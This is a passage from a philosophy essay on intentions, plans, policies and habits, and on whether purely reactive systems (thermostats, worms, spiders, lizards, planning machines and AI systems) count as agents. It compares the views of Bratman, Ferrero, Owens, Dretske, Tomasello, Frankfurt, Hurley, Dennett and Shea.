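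Cullity and Gerrans (2004), in *Agency and policy*, link the requirements on intentions to these two purposes. Plans can extend the influence of deliberation into the future only if intentions resist reconsideration and lead to action, and they can support coordination only if intentions are consistent and means-end coherent. The sister in the foyer, for example, cannot rely on someone who merely wants to see the play, or on someone who intends to be at the theatre and at the concert at the same hour.

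The need to coordinate would remain even if thinking took no time or effort. Two people who would be equally happy to meet at the theatre or at a café gain nothing by deliberating faster about which is better. They have to settle on one place and stick to it.

Requiring consistent intentions may seem too strict for people who do not yet know enough to choose. Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, describes a traveller who has decided to go either to a conference in Italy or to a festival in Austria at the same time, and who expects to find out later which would be better. Bratman holds that people are under rational pressure to combine their intentions into a single one. If the traveller separately intended to go to Italy and to Austria, he could not carry out the combined intention.

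Ferrero answers that the traveller has one intention with two stages. The traveller pursues both trips until he learns which is better or can no longer pursue both, and then he pursues only one. This differs from indifference. If someone offers you two cookies and you intend to take one or the other, you have no reason to keep both available, but the traveller has to keep both trips possible, which may mean paying for two sets of arrangements.

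Before the two trips conflict, his intention restricts him more than a plain intention to go to Italy would, because he must avoid preparing for Italy in ways that rule out Austria. A friend who needs to know his movements may find him easier to predict until then, but afterward he is harder to predict. Ferrero warns that people can abuse such intentions by taking on more and more incompatible projects and postponing every choice.

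### When to think again

Circumstances usually change at least a little after a person makes a plan. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, a judgement of what is desirable given what one knows so far. He saw no general reason to carry out an intention if the view of the situation behind it turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison hides the pressure on intentions to be stable.

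He accepts that a person must reconsider after some news, such as that the theatre has burned down. Other news only confirms the decision, as when she hears that the concert has a dull programme. The difficult cases lie in between. For example, she may find at the theatre that the tickets cost more than she expected, although she can afford one, or learn on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby, which she had not considered.

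Reconsidering takes time and may disrupt other plans that depend on the original one. If she switches to the quartet, she has to find her sister, change where they will eat and work out a new way home. Suppose the quartet is worth 3 more to her than the play, but rearranging the evening is a loss of 5. If she compared only the two performances, she might reasonably choose the quartet and end up worse off.

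A person usually can't work out by careful thought whether to reconsider an intention, since that thinking takes time too. Bratman observes that people who regularly tried would get stuck deliberating. People mostly rely on habits instead, including habits of noticing some changes and ignoring others. Bratman therefore judges a person's failure to reconsider by the habit behind it. If the habit can be expected to serve her rational desires well enough in the long run, it is reasonable for her not to reconsider when the habit leads her not to. If it was also reasonable to form the intention, it is reasonable to carry it out.

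Habits of reconsidering plans can differ in value, as an invented example shows. Suppose a person meets ten surprises in a year. She loses 3 points each time she reconsiders her plan, and only one of the ten surprises would lead her to a better plan, which gains her 20. She ends the year at 20 − 30 = −10 if she always reconsiders and at 0 if she never does. If she reconsiders only after large surprises, she might do so twice, including the time that matters, and end at 20 − 6 = 14. With this last habit she will sometimes keep a plan that she would have changed if she had thought about it, but Bratman thinks she may be reasonable to keep it. In judging a habit, he also considers its effect on her ability to coordinate, which these figures leave out.

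This gives intentions limited authority. Bratman assumes that practical rationality is ultimately a matter of satisfying rational desires. In his terms, the theatre-goer's intention to see the play provides a "framework reason", which helps determine what she should consider, but it does not make the play any better. The reason's force comes from what planning in general does for her desires. In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum would give intentions a far more modest role in the theory of practical rationality and return the main role to actions. Both philosophers could agree that she is right to leave the office at half past six, but they would still disagree about whether a theory of rationality needs special norms for the intention she had at breakfast.

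### Bold and cautious machines

Engineers who build planning programs have to decide how readily a machine should reconsider its plans. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed a design for agents with limited resources that represents the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions fairly directly. Many planning systems could already monitor a plan and make a new one, but their replanning components were designed as if the world would not change while they ran. If a robot takes a minute to replan, its new plan may already be out of date.

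In 1991 the computer scientists David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested different degrees of commitment in Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and an agent scores by reaching them before they disappear. Their "bold" agents finished a plan before reconsidering it, while "cautious" agents reconsidered often. Which kind did better depended on how quickly the world changed and how long planning took.

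A much simpler case, again with invented figures, shows how both factors can matter. Suppose every hole is ten steps away, and any hole that disappears does so when the agent is halfway there. The bold agent plans once and walks all ten steps, even if the hole has gone. The cautious agent plans before every step, so it notices the loss at once and turns to another hole. The table gives each agent's average time per hole reached, measured in steps.

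| | One hole in ten disappears | Eight holes in ten disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Planning takes as long as a step | Bold 12.2, cautious 21.1 | Bold 55, cautious 60 |
| Planning takes a tenth of a step | Bold 11.2, cautious 11.6 | Bold 50.5, cautious 33 |

In this example, the cautious agent does better only when planning takes little time and the world changes quickly. If planning is slow, the cautious agent loses more time checking its plans than the bold agent loses on wasted journeys. The example leaves out one advantage of caution, which is that an agent that looks up at every step may also notice a new hole close by. It also leaves out a disadvantage, which is that slower progress gives each hole more time to disappear.

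An agent can be bold about some things and cautious about others. For example, it could quickly check at every step whether its hole still exists, and make a new plan only when the hole is gone. The habits of reconsideration that Bratman describes serve the same purpose in people, letting them react to a few important changes without deliberating about every change.

Bratman restricts his defence of such habits in people because he does not want to justify sticking to a plan for its own sake. He conjectures that an unrestricted version, which relies more on long-run results, may suit someone designing the general architecture of a planning machine. Unlike the theatre-goer deciding what to do tonight, the designer is choosing how the machine will behave over its whole life.

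### From one evening to every lunchtime

The theatre plan covers a single occasion. In *Intention and Personal Policies* (1989), Bratman extended his theory to general intentions, which cover many. Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, gives the example of a policy of running every lunchtime. At noon on Tuesday, the runner sees that it is lunchtime and intends to run today, without having to weigh running against eating lunch. Her intention for Tuesday then works like any other, so she has to find her shoes and turn down a lunch invitation.

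The policy also affects which considerations she takes up. Owens describes it as having "an exclusion zone" around it. If she lives in a wet climate, she may regret a light summer shower and hope it stops, but she should not treat it as a reason to think about staying in. She should think again if there is a tropical storm, because it threatens her health and not just her comfort.

If she stays in because of the storm, she sets the policy aside for a day without giving it up, and it applies again on Wednesday without her having to readopt it. A person who had only intended to run on Tuesday would have no intention to run left if she stayed in. A person with the reactive rule "at noon, run" would go out into the storm unless she had another rule about storms.

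Ferrero points out that most ordinary intentions have unspoken conditions, so the runner's policy may really have been to run at lunchtime unless it was dangerous, in which case she followed it by staying in during the storm. This works for storms, but suppose she misses a run because an old friend is changing trains in the city and has one hour free, which she never considered when she adopted the policy. If this was also an unspoken condition, then so is every other good excuse, and nobody, including the runner, could say what the policy was. It is simpler to say that she had a policy and made an exception. But if she finds a special reason to stay in every day, she no longer has a policy of running.

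### Policies about what counts as a reason

A policy can also concern deliberation itself. Bratman explains valuing something, in the basic case, as having a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration when deciding how to act. People can recognise far more goods than they can build their lives around. Someone may judge both chess and gardening worthwhile but let only gardening influence how she spends her Saturdays. On this account, she values only gardening.

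Millgram illustrates these policies with a recruitment committee that decides, before looking at any applicants, to give heavy weight to an applicant's field, to use affirmative action only to break ties, and to ignore rank. Suppose a famous professor in the wrong field and a junior lecturer in the right one apply. A member who is impressed by professors will still want to appoint the professor, but under the policy that wish does not count. The policy determines how each fact about an applicant counts in the decision, whoever applies, without naming a candidate or listing responses to particular applications.

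Bratman uses such policies to explain how a person can disown some of her desires. Harry Frankfurt had proposed that a desire is truly a person's own if she also has a second desire, to act on the first. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wants not to act on that desire would therefore disown it. But the second desire is also just a desire, so we can ask what makes it more truly hers than the first. Adding a third desire would raise the same question.

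Bratman's answer is that a policy connects a person's decisions over time. The gardener orders seeds in January and weeds in June because of the same policy about what matters to her. Bratman thinks such connections help make her one continuing person. A sudden wish to pave over the garden doesn't connect her decisions in this way, so he takes the policy, not the wish, to express where she stands.

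In Millgram's account of the theory, a policy qualifies only if it does not conflict with the person's other policies of this kind and does what it appears to do. He imagines a writer whose policy is not to begin until he has sharpened his pencils, made coffee, read all the relevant literature and reorganised his files. The policy's real function is to put off writing, but this is not part of its content. The person also must not hold the policy just because it is expedient to hold it, as she would if someone were paying her to.

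### Are these really the agent's reasons?

Millgram thinks this last condition causes trouble. Judgements about what is good often leave a choice open. A driver going to San Francisco can take Highway 101 or 280, and if nothing she values favours either, she just picks one. Millgram argues that a person's judgements about value are even less likely to determine her policies about reasons. She needs some policy, several would do, and she adopts one of them. But then she seems to have adopted it because having a policy was expedient, and the theory excludes policies held for that reason.

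He also suspects that such a person would only be pretending. Some universities have honour codes that require staff to treat students as if they do not cheat. A professor who is sure that a student has cheated may keep up the pretence in everything he says and does, but he still does not believe that the student did the work. Similarly, a department may resolve to ignore candidates' strengths in history when it makes an appointment. A member can comply without thinking that those strengths are irrelevant, and can tell herself that the policy is the department's and not hers. Millgram notes that Bratman briefly discusses this attitude towards group decisions, but Millgram is asking about someone who has adopted the policy alone and so has no department to distance herself from.

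Bratman's account of valuing suggests a reply. Unlike the professor, who acts as if something he believes is false were true, the gardener believes that gardening is good when she treats it as a reason for spending Saturday outdoors. She could have chosen chess, but choosing one real good over another is not pretending. It may have been expedient for her to have some settled interest, but that does not mean she cares about gardening only because it is expedient to care, as someone would if a seed company paid them to care.

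The reply is less convincing when a policy sets exact weights. Suppose the gardener gives her garden twice the weight of her friendships, only because she needs some ratio to plan her weekends. If she does not believe that gardens matter more than friends, she has a reason to keep the ratio stable but no reason to think it right. When a friend asks for help on a Saturday in May, following the ratio may mean staying with the seedlings. She would then be following a procedure she does not believe in, much like the member of the department.

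Millgram objects more broadly to the picture of a person unified by lasting policies. He argues that human beings repeatedly specialise, and so normally live their lives in segments. He also argues that if someone discovers she has been completely wrong about what matters, the usual theories do not let her face up to this properly, by deciding on a new way of handling her situation. In Bratman's version, her policies determine what counts as a reason, so they also determine what can count as a reason for replacing them.

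### A policy is not a habit

The runner's colleague takes a walk every day but, unlike her, never decided to make it a routine. He went on Monday because it was sunny, on Tuesday to distract himself from work and on Wednesday to get away from a family row, and by Friday he was in the habit. Owens uses a case like this to separate habits from policies. A person adopts a policy for reasons that favour the whole pattern, such as the benefits of regular exercise, whereas a habit grows out of separate choices made for reasons that can even conflict. Owens imagines someone who walks on the first day to please his parents and on the second to defy them.

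The difference matters when the reasons for a policy no longer apply. Owens supposes that he runs every morning because he thinks it will add five years to his life, and then learns that running is more likely to give him a seizure. He now has to reconsider. If he keeps running simply because it is his policy, his running no longer makes sense, and Owens compares the policy to a hypnotic suggestion. One advantage of a policy is that he can forget his reasons for it, but he can't know that they no longer apply and still run as a matter of policy.

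A habit does not depend on its original reasons in this way. The walker may know that none of his original reasons for going out apply today, and it can still make sense for him to walk out of habit. Owens gives the example of Chris, who has always worn trunks and arrives at a beach where nearly everyone is naked. He thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps them on, without asking whether there is any reason to do so here. Owens considers this a free and intentional choice. It remains under Chris's control because he would act differently if he came to think the habit itself had no value.

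Owens argues that Chris need not see any good in keeping his trunks on, such as avoiding embarrassment or saving himself the trouble of deciding. Chris may be proud of his body, and a person who weighs up how much trouble a habit saves him is no longer acting from habit. A habit that happens to be useful does not make sense of the action either. Someone with an unexplained craving for sawdust might be correcting a vitamin deficiency by eating it, but this would not make sense of what he was doing if he saw no point in it. Owens admits that habit rarely works alone, so pure cases like Chris's may be uncommon. The contrast with policies still holds, because the runner's reasons bear on whether she should continue in a way that the walker's do not.

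Chris is following a reactive rule, but he thinks about what to do and makes a choice, unlike a rat that presses a lever from habit. Owens sets aside automatic routines, such as probing a gap in your teeth with your tongue, which involve no choice.

Telling someone that her reasons have lapsed resembles the devaluation test on rats, but it is a weaker test. Owens describes what it would make sense to do, and people do not always do that. If the runner still goes out after hearing about the seizures, she may have been running from habit for years, she may be holding on to a policy irrationally, or she may not believe the news.

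Policies depend on habits. The runner ignores a rain shower without deliberating, because the policy was meant to spare her from deliberating. A commitment that guides a person flexibly over many years therefore relies, from day to day, on quick, unexamined responses.

### Making a reactive rule on purpose

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied a way of adding such a response deliberately. An if-then plan, which he calls an implementation intention, links a particular situation to an act that serves an aim the person already has. It takes the form "If situation X arises, I will do Y." The runner's policy is to run at lunchtime, but it doesn't specify how she will break off from her work. She can add the plan "if the noon bell rings, I will save my document and put on my shoes." The theatre-goer can decide to go straight to the lift when her last meeting ends.

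The person chooses beforehand a situation she is likely to notice and an act that will help. When the situation arises, it should prompt the act without further thought. Her plan resembles a designer's table of responses compiled from a goal, except that she has written only one row and has kept the goal, so if the bell is broken, she can still look at the clock and remember that she meant to run.

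An if-then plan works best when it settles a detail that the policy leaves open and that is easy to specify in advance. For example, "If the waiter offers dessert, I will order coffee" gives a dieter a specific act to perform. "If I am hungry, I will eat sensibly" would add little, because she would still have to work out at the table what was sensible.

When the runner learns that running could give her a seizure, she has good reason to abandon the policy at once, but she may still look for her shoes when the noon bell rings. She may then need to remove that response. Because she set it up with a single decision, it may be much weaker than the response of a rat that has earned 500 pellets. She also knows why she has the response, unlike the rat, so she can put the shoes back and plan to do something else when the bell rings.

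## Does an agent need more than reactive rules?

The runner follows a reactive rule when she reaches for her shoes at the noon bell, but she also adopted that rule and can drop it. It is harder to say whether a system with only reactive rules could be an agent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), which proposes a definition of "agent" for artificial intelligence, excludes purely reactive systems. Other writers attribute agency to spiders and even to single cells.

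### Whose success is it?

The argument that purely reactive systems are not agents starts from the idea that an agent does things for the sake of something. If a rat presses a lever for the sake of food, the prospect of food helps explain why it is pressing now. In a purely reactive system, the situation triggers the act and would do so whatever the result, as when a thermostat keeps a cooling unit running in a cold room. A rule's good results may explain why an engineer installed it or why natural selection preserved it, but not why the system applies it now. The argument concludes that the system does not act for the sake of anything, and that the credit for its success goes to the engineer or to selection.

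O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, makes a similar point with an imaginary bee. Sensing nectar nearby directly triggers the bee to fly towards it, without any desire, and the bee keeps trying despite abundant evidence that a barrier is in the way. If the bee also had a desire for nectar, which weakened when the nectar was out of reach, it could give up. But O'Brien thinks the bee would still look like a "site" of causal processes rather than a source of them if nature supplied the desire and the surroundings controlled its strength. She suggests that an intentional agent must be able to suppress such desires without its immediate surroundings determining when it does so.

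This is too demanding if we only want to know whether a creature acts for the sake of something. People do not choose to get hungry, and the smell of bread makes them hungrier, yet they go to the baker's for the sake of bread. Independence from a designer also may not give an agent control. O'Brien imagines a computer that has a desire from its designer but suppresses it 80 per cent of the time and acts on it the rest. The designer no longer determines what the computer does each time, but O'Brien doubts that the computer is in control. It seems better to set aside where a desire came from and ask whether the results of an act help explain why it happened.

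### Reasons that come from learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), described how the results of an animal's act can help explain the act even if the animal does not foresee them. He began by distinguishing what a thing means from what it does. If a soprano shatters a glass by singing a word on a high note, the glass would have shattered whatever the word meant. Dretske wanted to know when the meaning of an animal's internal state affects what the animal does.

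He distinguished two kinds of cause. A triggering cause makes something happen at a particular moment, and a structuring cause explains why that trigger has that effect. In a thermostat, the room cools, a metal strip bends and closes a circuit, and the furnace starts. The cold is the triggering cause. The same strip could have rung a bell, but it starts the furnace because an installer connected them, knowing that the strip's bend indicates the temperature. What the strip indicates therefore matters only through the installer's thinking.

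Learning can do the installer's job inside an animal. Suppose a young bird eats an orange-and-black butterfly, gets sick, and from then on refuses butterflies with those markings. The markings now make the bird turn away because, in its own experience, they went with poison. On Dretske's account, a state in its brain has acquired the job of indicating poison. The bird turns away for a reason of its own, and it can make a mistake by refusing a harmless butterfly that looks the same.

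The bird may have only the rule "if orange and black, refuse". Thorndike's cat, which need not expect anything from pressing the latch, would also qualify, because pressing it had let that same cat out of that box before. So Dretske draws his line between reactive rules that an individual learned from results and those that it inherited or got from a designer, not between reactive rules and means-end reasoning.

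Natural selection also builds responses because of what a state indicates. Many moths have ears that detect the cries of hunting bats, and they dive when they hear them. Dretske replied that selection explains why there are so many moths of this kind, but not why a given moth dives. Similarly, if a choir admits only people who sing in tune, the entrance test explains why everyone in the choir sings in tune, but Maria, one of its members, sings in tune because she had lessons. The comparison is imperfect because selection acted on the moth's ancestors for millions of years and so affected which ears it could inherit, while the choir had no such influence on Maria's ancestry.

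His view also implies, oddly, that if an animal were born with exactly the brain that training gave to another, the two would respond alike to the next butterfly, but only the trained one would have a reason for its response.

### The worm and the lizard

In *The Evolution of Agency*, the psychologist Tomasello judges whether an animal is an agent by how it controls its behaviour, regardless of where that control came from. No animal is born prepared for every situation it might meet. Some animals therefore work as feedback control systems, and Tomasello counts these as agents. They pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation and monitor whether their actions are working. He identifies four types of agency among the ancestors of humans, beginning with the goal-directed agency of early vertebrates.

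In his 2022 book, Tomasello uses *C. elegans* as his example of an animal without agency, according to emptywheel's blog post *Free Will Agency and Evolution* (2023). This millimetre-long worm moves towards the bacteria it eats and away from harmful chemicals. His simplest agents are lizards. emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency* describes one that keeps checking its surroundings while it eats. When a snake approaches, the lizard stops eating, spreads its frill, runs and then climbs a tree. Its goals of eating and avoiding predators are hard-wired, but at each point it decides whether to go ahead or stop. A squirrel, Tomasello's example of the next type of agent, has a harder decision when it sees a nut on a lower branch, because it must choose between jumping down and turning back.

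This description of the lizard's behaviour also fits an ordered list of reactive rules, like those of the robot with the mug: if a snake is close, run; if something is moving, stop and look; otherwise, eat. To place the lizard above the worm, Tomasello needs evidence that the lizard monitors whether its acts are working, for instance that it tries something else when running does not take it farther from the snake.

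*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* accepts that agency has levels but finds no reason to start them with reptiles, because many fish and some invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways. Even the worm can learn to avoid salt, which it normally approaches, after starving in salty surroundings. On Dretske's account, the worm might then be avoiding salt for a reason of its own, although Tomasello ranks it below agents.

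### A spider with strings on its legs

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking across a table with the same spider when a boy ties strings to its legs and moves them in the same pattern. The spider acts only in the first case. Frankfurt held that the same contrast exists between a person who raises her arm and a person whose arm somebody else lifts. But spiders lack the higher faculties that people use to deliberate. *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* presents him as concluding from this that no faculty spiders lack can explain the difference between acting and merely moving.

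Frankfurt explained the difference by guidance, that is, by whether the creature controls the movement while it is going on. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* contrasts his view with causal theories of action, which explain the difference by whether the right mental states caused the movement. If one of its feet slips, the spider adjusts the others. Such adjustments are not enough for guidance, because the creature itself must control them. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, which serves a purpose, but a mechanism in her eyes controls the widening and she does not.

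We then need to say when the spider itself is in control, rather than a mechanism inside it. Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, appeals to the coordinated behaviour of the whole organism. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface in coordination. Burge counts this as something the paramecium does, whereas digestion is something that goes on inside it. He reserves "representation" for states such as perceptions, which can keep track of an object's size or shape as the view of it changes, and he does not think a paramecium has any. Its swimming can still succeed or fail, because it can serve the creature's needs well or badly.

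Frankfurt may have chosen the wrong animal. *Don’t Spiders Have Intentions?* points to *Portia labiata*, a jumping spider that stalks other spiders. If it plans its hunts, it has one of the faculties that Frankfurt assumed spiders lack. Frankfurt would then need a simpler creature for his argument, such as Burge's paramecium.

### Do they disagree about the worm?

A philosopher who excludes reactive systems may say that the worm is not an agent, while Burge's view implies that it is. We can test whether they really disagree by replacing the word "agent" with what each means by it. The first philosopher means that the worm does not choose its movements by considering what they would lead to. Burge means that the worm as a whole moves itself in ways that serve its needs. Each can accept the other's claim, and both can accept Dretske's claim that the worm's inborn responses do not come from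 anything it has learned.

The same confusion can arise with theories of action. University of Notre Dame's *Questions about intentional action* (2009) lists several things such a theory might cover, including actions done for a reason, actions done self-consciously and deliberately, and actions that the agent guides. Spiders guide their movements without deliberating about them, so their movements fit the third description but not the second.

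Butterfill finds a similar situation in a dispute over how reasons explain actions. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Some philosophers think her liking for lilies is his reason because he believes she likes them. Others think it is his reason because buying lilies normally serves his purpose only if she likes them. Butterfill argues that there are two kinds of purposive action and each group has described one. A person who runs for the last bus may not know whether she is trying to reach the door or hoping the driver will see her. She runs for a purpose, but she does not run because she finds running reasonable, as someone who has thought it over does.

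Some of the disagreement remains after this test. Frankfurt claimed that the contrast between doing something and having it happen to you is the same for the spider and the person. If he is right, this contrast can't be explained in terms of plans or reflection. Someone who thinks that people act only when they have reasons in mind must deny that the contrast is the same. The two sides also differ about purpose. According to the argument against reactive systems, the spider's success is due to natural selection, whereas according to the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its leg movements have a purpose for the spider itself.

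The starting point may influence which side seems right. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who begin with human intentional action find it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. *Why people are atypical agents* instead takes insects and other simple feedback systems as the standard examples, and treats people, like countries and companies, as agents only by extension.

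### One end, several means

In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley describes a middle ground between a stimulus-response system, in which a given stimulus always produces the same response, and a creature that can reason about anything. An intentional agent's means are not tied to particular ends, so the animal can try another way of reaching a goal when one fails, and it can use the same act for different goals. Hurley holds that such an animal can have reasons of its own even if it lacks general concepts.

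An agent may be able to act for reasons in only one part of its life. Suppose a monkey sees that A dominates B and B dominates C. She might infer that A dominates C, and use this to decide whom to avoid and whom to groom. Yet she might be unable to make the same kind of inference about the amounts of fruit on three trees. Hurley offers this as a possibility, not a finding, and calls such limited areas "islands of practical rationality".

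An animal can also be flexible about ends without being flexible about means. In experiments that Hurley cites, rats approached a feeding place less as soon as they had learned to dislike the food, but they kept approaching even when doing so cancelled the food. Lever pressing showed the opposite pattern, and a new dislike of the food didn't affect it until the rats had tasted the food again. Heyes and Dickinson count the pressing as intentional action, but not the approach.

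A thermostat that controls both a heater and a cooler seems to pass Hurley's test, since it uses different means to hold one temperature and the same heater for whatever temperature the owner selects. But Hurley denies that it has reasons, because it cannot make a mistake. If it keeps a room at 18 degrees, nothing in its workings alone makes this a failed attempt at 20 rather than a successful attempt at 18. An animal's history in its environment gives its behaviour a function, which provides a standard by which an act can be the wrong means to its end. Hurley is inclined to think that such a history, together with fairly complex and flexible control, is enough for having reasons, though she admits she has no conclusive argument.

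A thermostat has a function too, because its manufacturer made it to control temperature, and a repairer can call it faulty. Hurley therefore has to exclude it mainly because its control is so simple, and it is hard to say how much more complex a system would have to be.

### Letting prediction decide

Dennett avoids the problem of a threshold. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what makes sense given them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that, on this approach, we may attribute mental states to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In Dennett's example of a useless attribution, we could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and knows it can do so by keeping still, but we would learn nothing new. The stance helps a little with a thermostat, because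 somebody who knows nothing about metal strips can use it to predict that the thermostat will start the heater when the room gets cold. It helps a great deal with a human chess opponent.

On this view, a creature can follow reactive rules and still have aims. Dennett classes most birds as situation-action machines, but a birdwatcher may best predict a bird's movements by assuming it wants worms and wants to avoid cats.

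Defenders of the standard theory of action hold that an intentional action is one that the agent's desires, beliefs or intentions cause in the right way. They therefore usually require that the agent really have those states, not just that attributing them predicts its behaviour. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive can sometimes explain behaviour as well as a desire can. For example, thirst might keep an animal moving until it reaches water, even if the animal doesn't represent water as something to find.

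A similar doubt arises about artificial systems, whose outputs may not reflect stable inner states that work as beliefs. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) replies that a system could develop such states as a by-product of training, even if its training algorithm only reduces a measure of error. This is a good reason not to rule them out in advance. To find out whether a given system has them, researchers need evidence about its inner workings, like the evidence they obtained from the networks that play Sokoban.

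### Planners as one kind of agent

In Bratman's view, an agent can act for a purpose without planning, but people do both. A cat, for example, can stalk a pigeon for a purpose without having a policy. Bratman's argument that a person's policies about reasons can determine where she stands is part of his account of what he calls "full-blown agency". Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, similarly lists long-term planning among the features of "full-blooded" human agency, along with the special knowledge people have of what they are doing and why.

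The philosopher David Velleman thought that the standard theory leaves the agent out even of much human behaviour. A person can disown any ordinary desire that moves her, so he looked for a motive that she could not disown, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Alfred Mele replied that no desire can play the part of the agent, because desires do not deliberate and decide as agents do. In his view, somebody who acts on a desire she disowns still takes part in the action, though defectively. This seems right about a smoker who lights a cigarette against her own policy, since she fails to govern herself but still performs the action.

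O’Brien compares a cat with a child. A hungry cat stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog and retreats. A hungry child reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown and stops, because the apple is her friend's and it would be wrong to take it. Both stop, but the child treats a fact as a reason, sees that she has more than one option and knows that others could criticise her. O’Brien prefers to count both as intentional agents in a broad sense, and to use abilities like these to distinguish kinds of intentional agent.

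Ferrero asks how such kinds of agency are related. Planning may be an extra ability that leaves simpler purposive behaviour unchanged, or it may transform that behaviour, so that even a planner's habits differ in kind from an animal's. The runner, unlike the bee, knows why she has her noon response, but this does not show that the response itself works differently while it is happening.

### Agency by degrees

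In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replaces the yes-or-no question with a profile of how goal-directed and autonomous a system is, how directly it can affect the world, and how well it can plan for the long term and act for reasons. A worm plans nothing but affects its surroundings directly, unlike a chess program, which may plan well but affects nothing beyond the board. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also grades systems, by how they generate actions, model outcomes and adapt. It classes the thermostat as reactive and as having no model of outcomes, since the only model is implicit in the thermostat's design.

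A profile avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but someone still has to choose its dimensions. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that many accounts omit an important one, which is how well a system keeps its goals from undermining one another. Suppose a household robot has two goals, to keep the kitchen table clear and to keep its owner's tools within reach. It takes the tools to the cupboard to serve the first goal, then brings them back to serve the second. It may calculate each trip perfectly and still achieve nothing overall, because the trips undo each other.

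Shea gives a human example in *Representation and Agency*, a 2026 summary of the argument. He wants food, but he also wants his friends to think well of him, so he avoids gorging himself at a buffet. To act coherently, he has to weigh these goals against each other in a fairly stable way. If he favoured one at the other's expense and then did the opposite shortly afterwards, he would be worse at achieving either.

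Dennett's approach already requires coherence, because behaviour has to form a coherent pattern before beliefs and desires can help to predict it. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) adopts the intentional stance, and so measures agency by how robustly a system adapts its behaviour to achieve "coherent goals". A researcher who looks for real representations inside a system, however, may find two goals, each with a good method for achieving it, and nothing that relates them. Shea concludes that people who define agency by inner representations must add coherence as a further requirement.

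The more capable a system is, the more it needs a way to keep its goals coherent. A thermostat with a single target has no conflicting goals, but a planner can find many ways of achieving one goal at the expense of another. A simple way to prevent this is to act on the strongest need, though an animal that is almost equally hungry and thirsty may keep turning back before it reaches food or water. Bratman describes a more elaborate way, in which an agent has policies about what to treat as a reason. Shea accepts that people are often quite incoherent, which is a good reason to treat coherence as a matter of degree.

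Several recent definitions of an artificial agent require more than reactive rules, but they differ on what else is needed. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* requires planning over several steps, which excludes a language model that selects its replies from the immediate context alone. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires a system to model the outcomes of its possible actions. Drescher's choice machine would meet this condition, but Burge's paramecium presumably would not. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) holds that agency begins when a system organises its actions around an aim. The paper treats the whole loop of language model, memory, tools and planners as the agent, so a part that only responds to its input can still belong to an agent.

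Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because the systems work within pre-programmed objectives. But evolution fixed the lizard's goals as firmly as any engineer could. If a goal set from outside rules out agency, then the lizard is not an agent, and much of what people do when they are hungry does not count as agency either.

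### Four cases

A woman driving to the shop on Saturday turns towards her office out of habit. The next week she hears about roadworks before she leaves and plans another route. The table compares her, as the habitual driver on the first trip and the planner on the second, with a thermostat and the worm. Some entries apply a view to a case its author did not discuss, such as Frankfurt's view to the worm.

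| Position | Thermostat | Worm | Habitual driver | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent chooses acts by their results | No | No | She is an agent, but does not act as one in making this turn | Yes |
| Dretske: reasons come from learning | No, the reasons are the installer's | Not in its inborn responses | Yes, because she learned the turn | Yes |
| Tomasello: goals, decisions and monitoring | Probably not, because it makes no real decisions | No | Yes | Yes |
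| Frankfurt and Burge: the creature guides itself | Probably not, because there is no creature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hurley: ends and means come apart | No, because it cannot make mistakes | Only if it can reach one end by different means | Yes, and the turn is a mistake | Yes |
| Dennett: aims that help to predict | Barely | Yes, as far as they help | Yes, though they mislead us about this turn | Yes |
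| Bratman: planning is one kind of agency | Not a planner | Not a planner, but perhaps purposive | A planner whose plan fails to guide this turn | Yes |
| Shea: coherence is one dimension | Nothing to reconcile | Little to reconcile | Coherent in general, with a lapse | More coherent |

The case is difficult because one can assess either the driver or her turn. Ferrero notes that agency is a capacity an agent can have without exercising. Someone who thinks that agents choose acts by their results can therefore call her an agent while denying that she exercised agency at the junction. Frankfurt would not need this distinction. He argued that a driver coasting downhill still guides the car as long as she is ready to step in. The woman at the junction steers round the corner and would brake for a cyclist, so she guides the car, even though it is to the wrong place.

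### What they still disagree about

If everyone replaced the word "agent" with talk of choosing by results, learning, guiding one's own body and planning, most of the rows would no longer conflict. The dispute over inherited purposes would remain, because Dretske and Burge could agree about how a worm moves and how its ancestors survived, yet disagree about whether finding food is the worm's own purpose. Part of this dispute is about whether natural selection explains why an individual has its traits or only why a population does, which biologists and philosophers would have to settle even if nobody cared about agency.

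Dennett and his critics would also still disagree about systems that behave alike but work differently, such as Block's conversation machine. Someone who thinks wanting requires real inner states will deny that the machine wants to please the judge, however well assuming it does predicts its replies for an hour.

People could still disagree about whether the driver's turn is the same kind of event as a worm's turn. She will feel foolish, say that she meant to go to the shop, and drive back. If planning transforms an agent's other abilities, the turn was already a planner's mistake when she made it. If planning is only an addition, it had no part in the turn and began to matter when she noticed where she was.

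Other disagreements are about particular animals, and experiments could help settle them. For example, a researcher could set up a situation where running doesn't get a lizard any farther from a threat, then see whether the lizard tries something else. The researcher wouldn't first have to decide whether to call the lizard an agent.

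## When the moment comes, why follow the policy?

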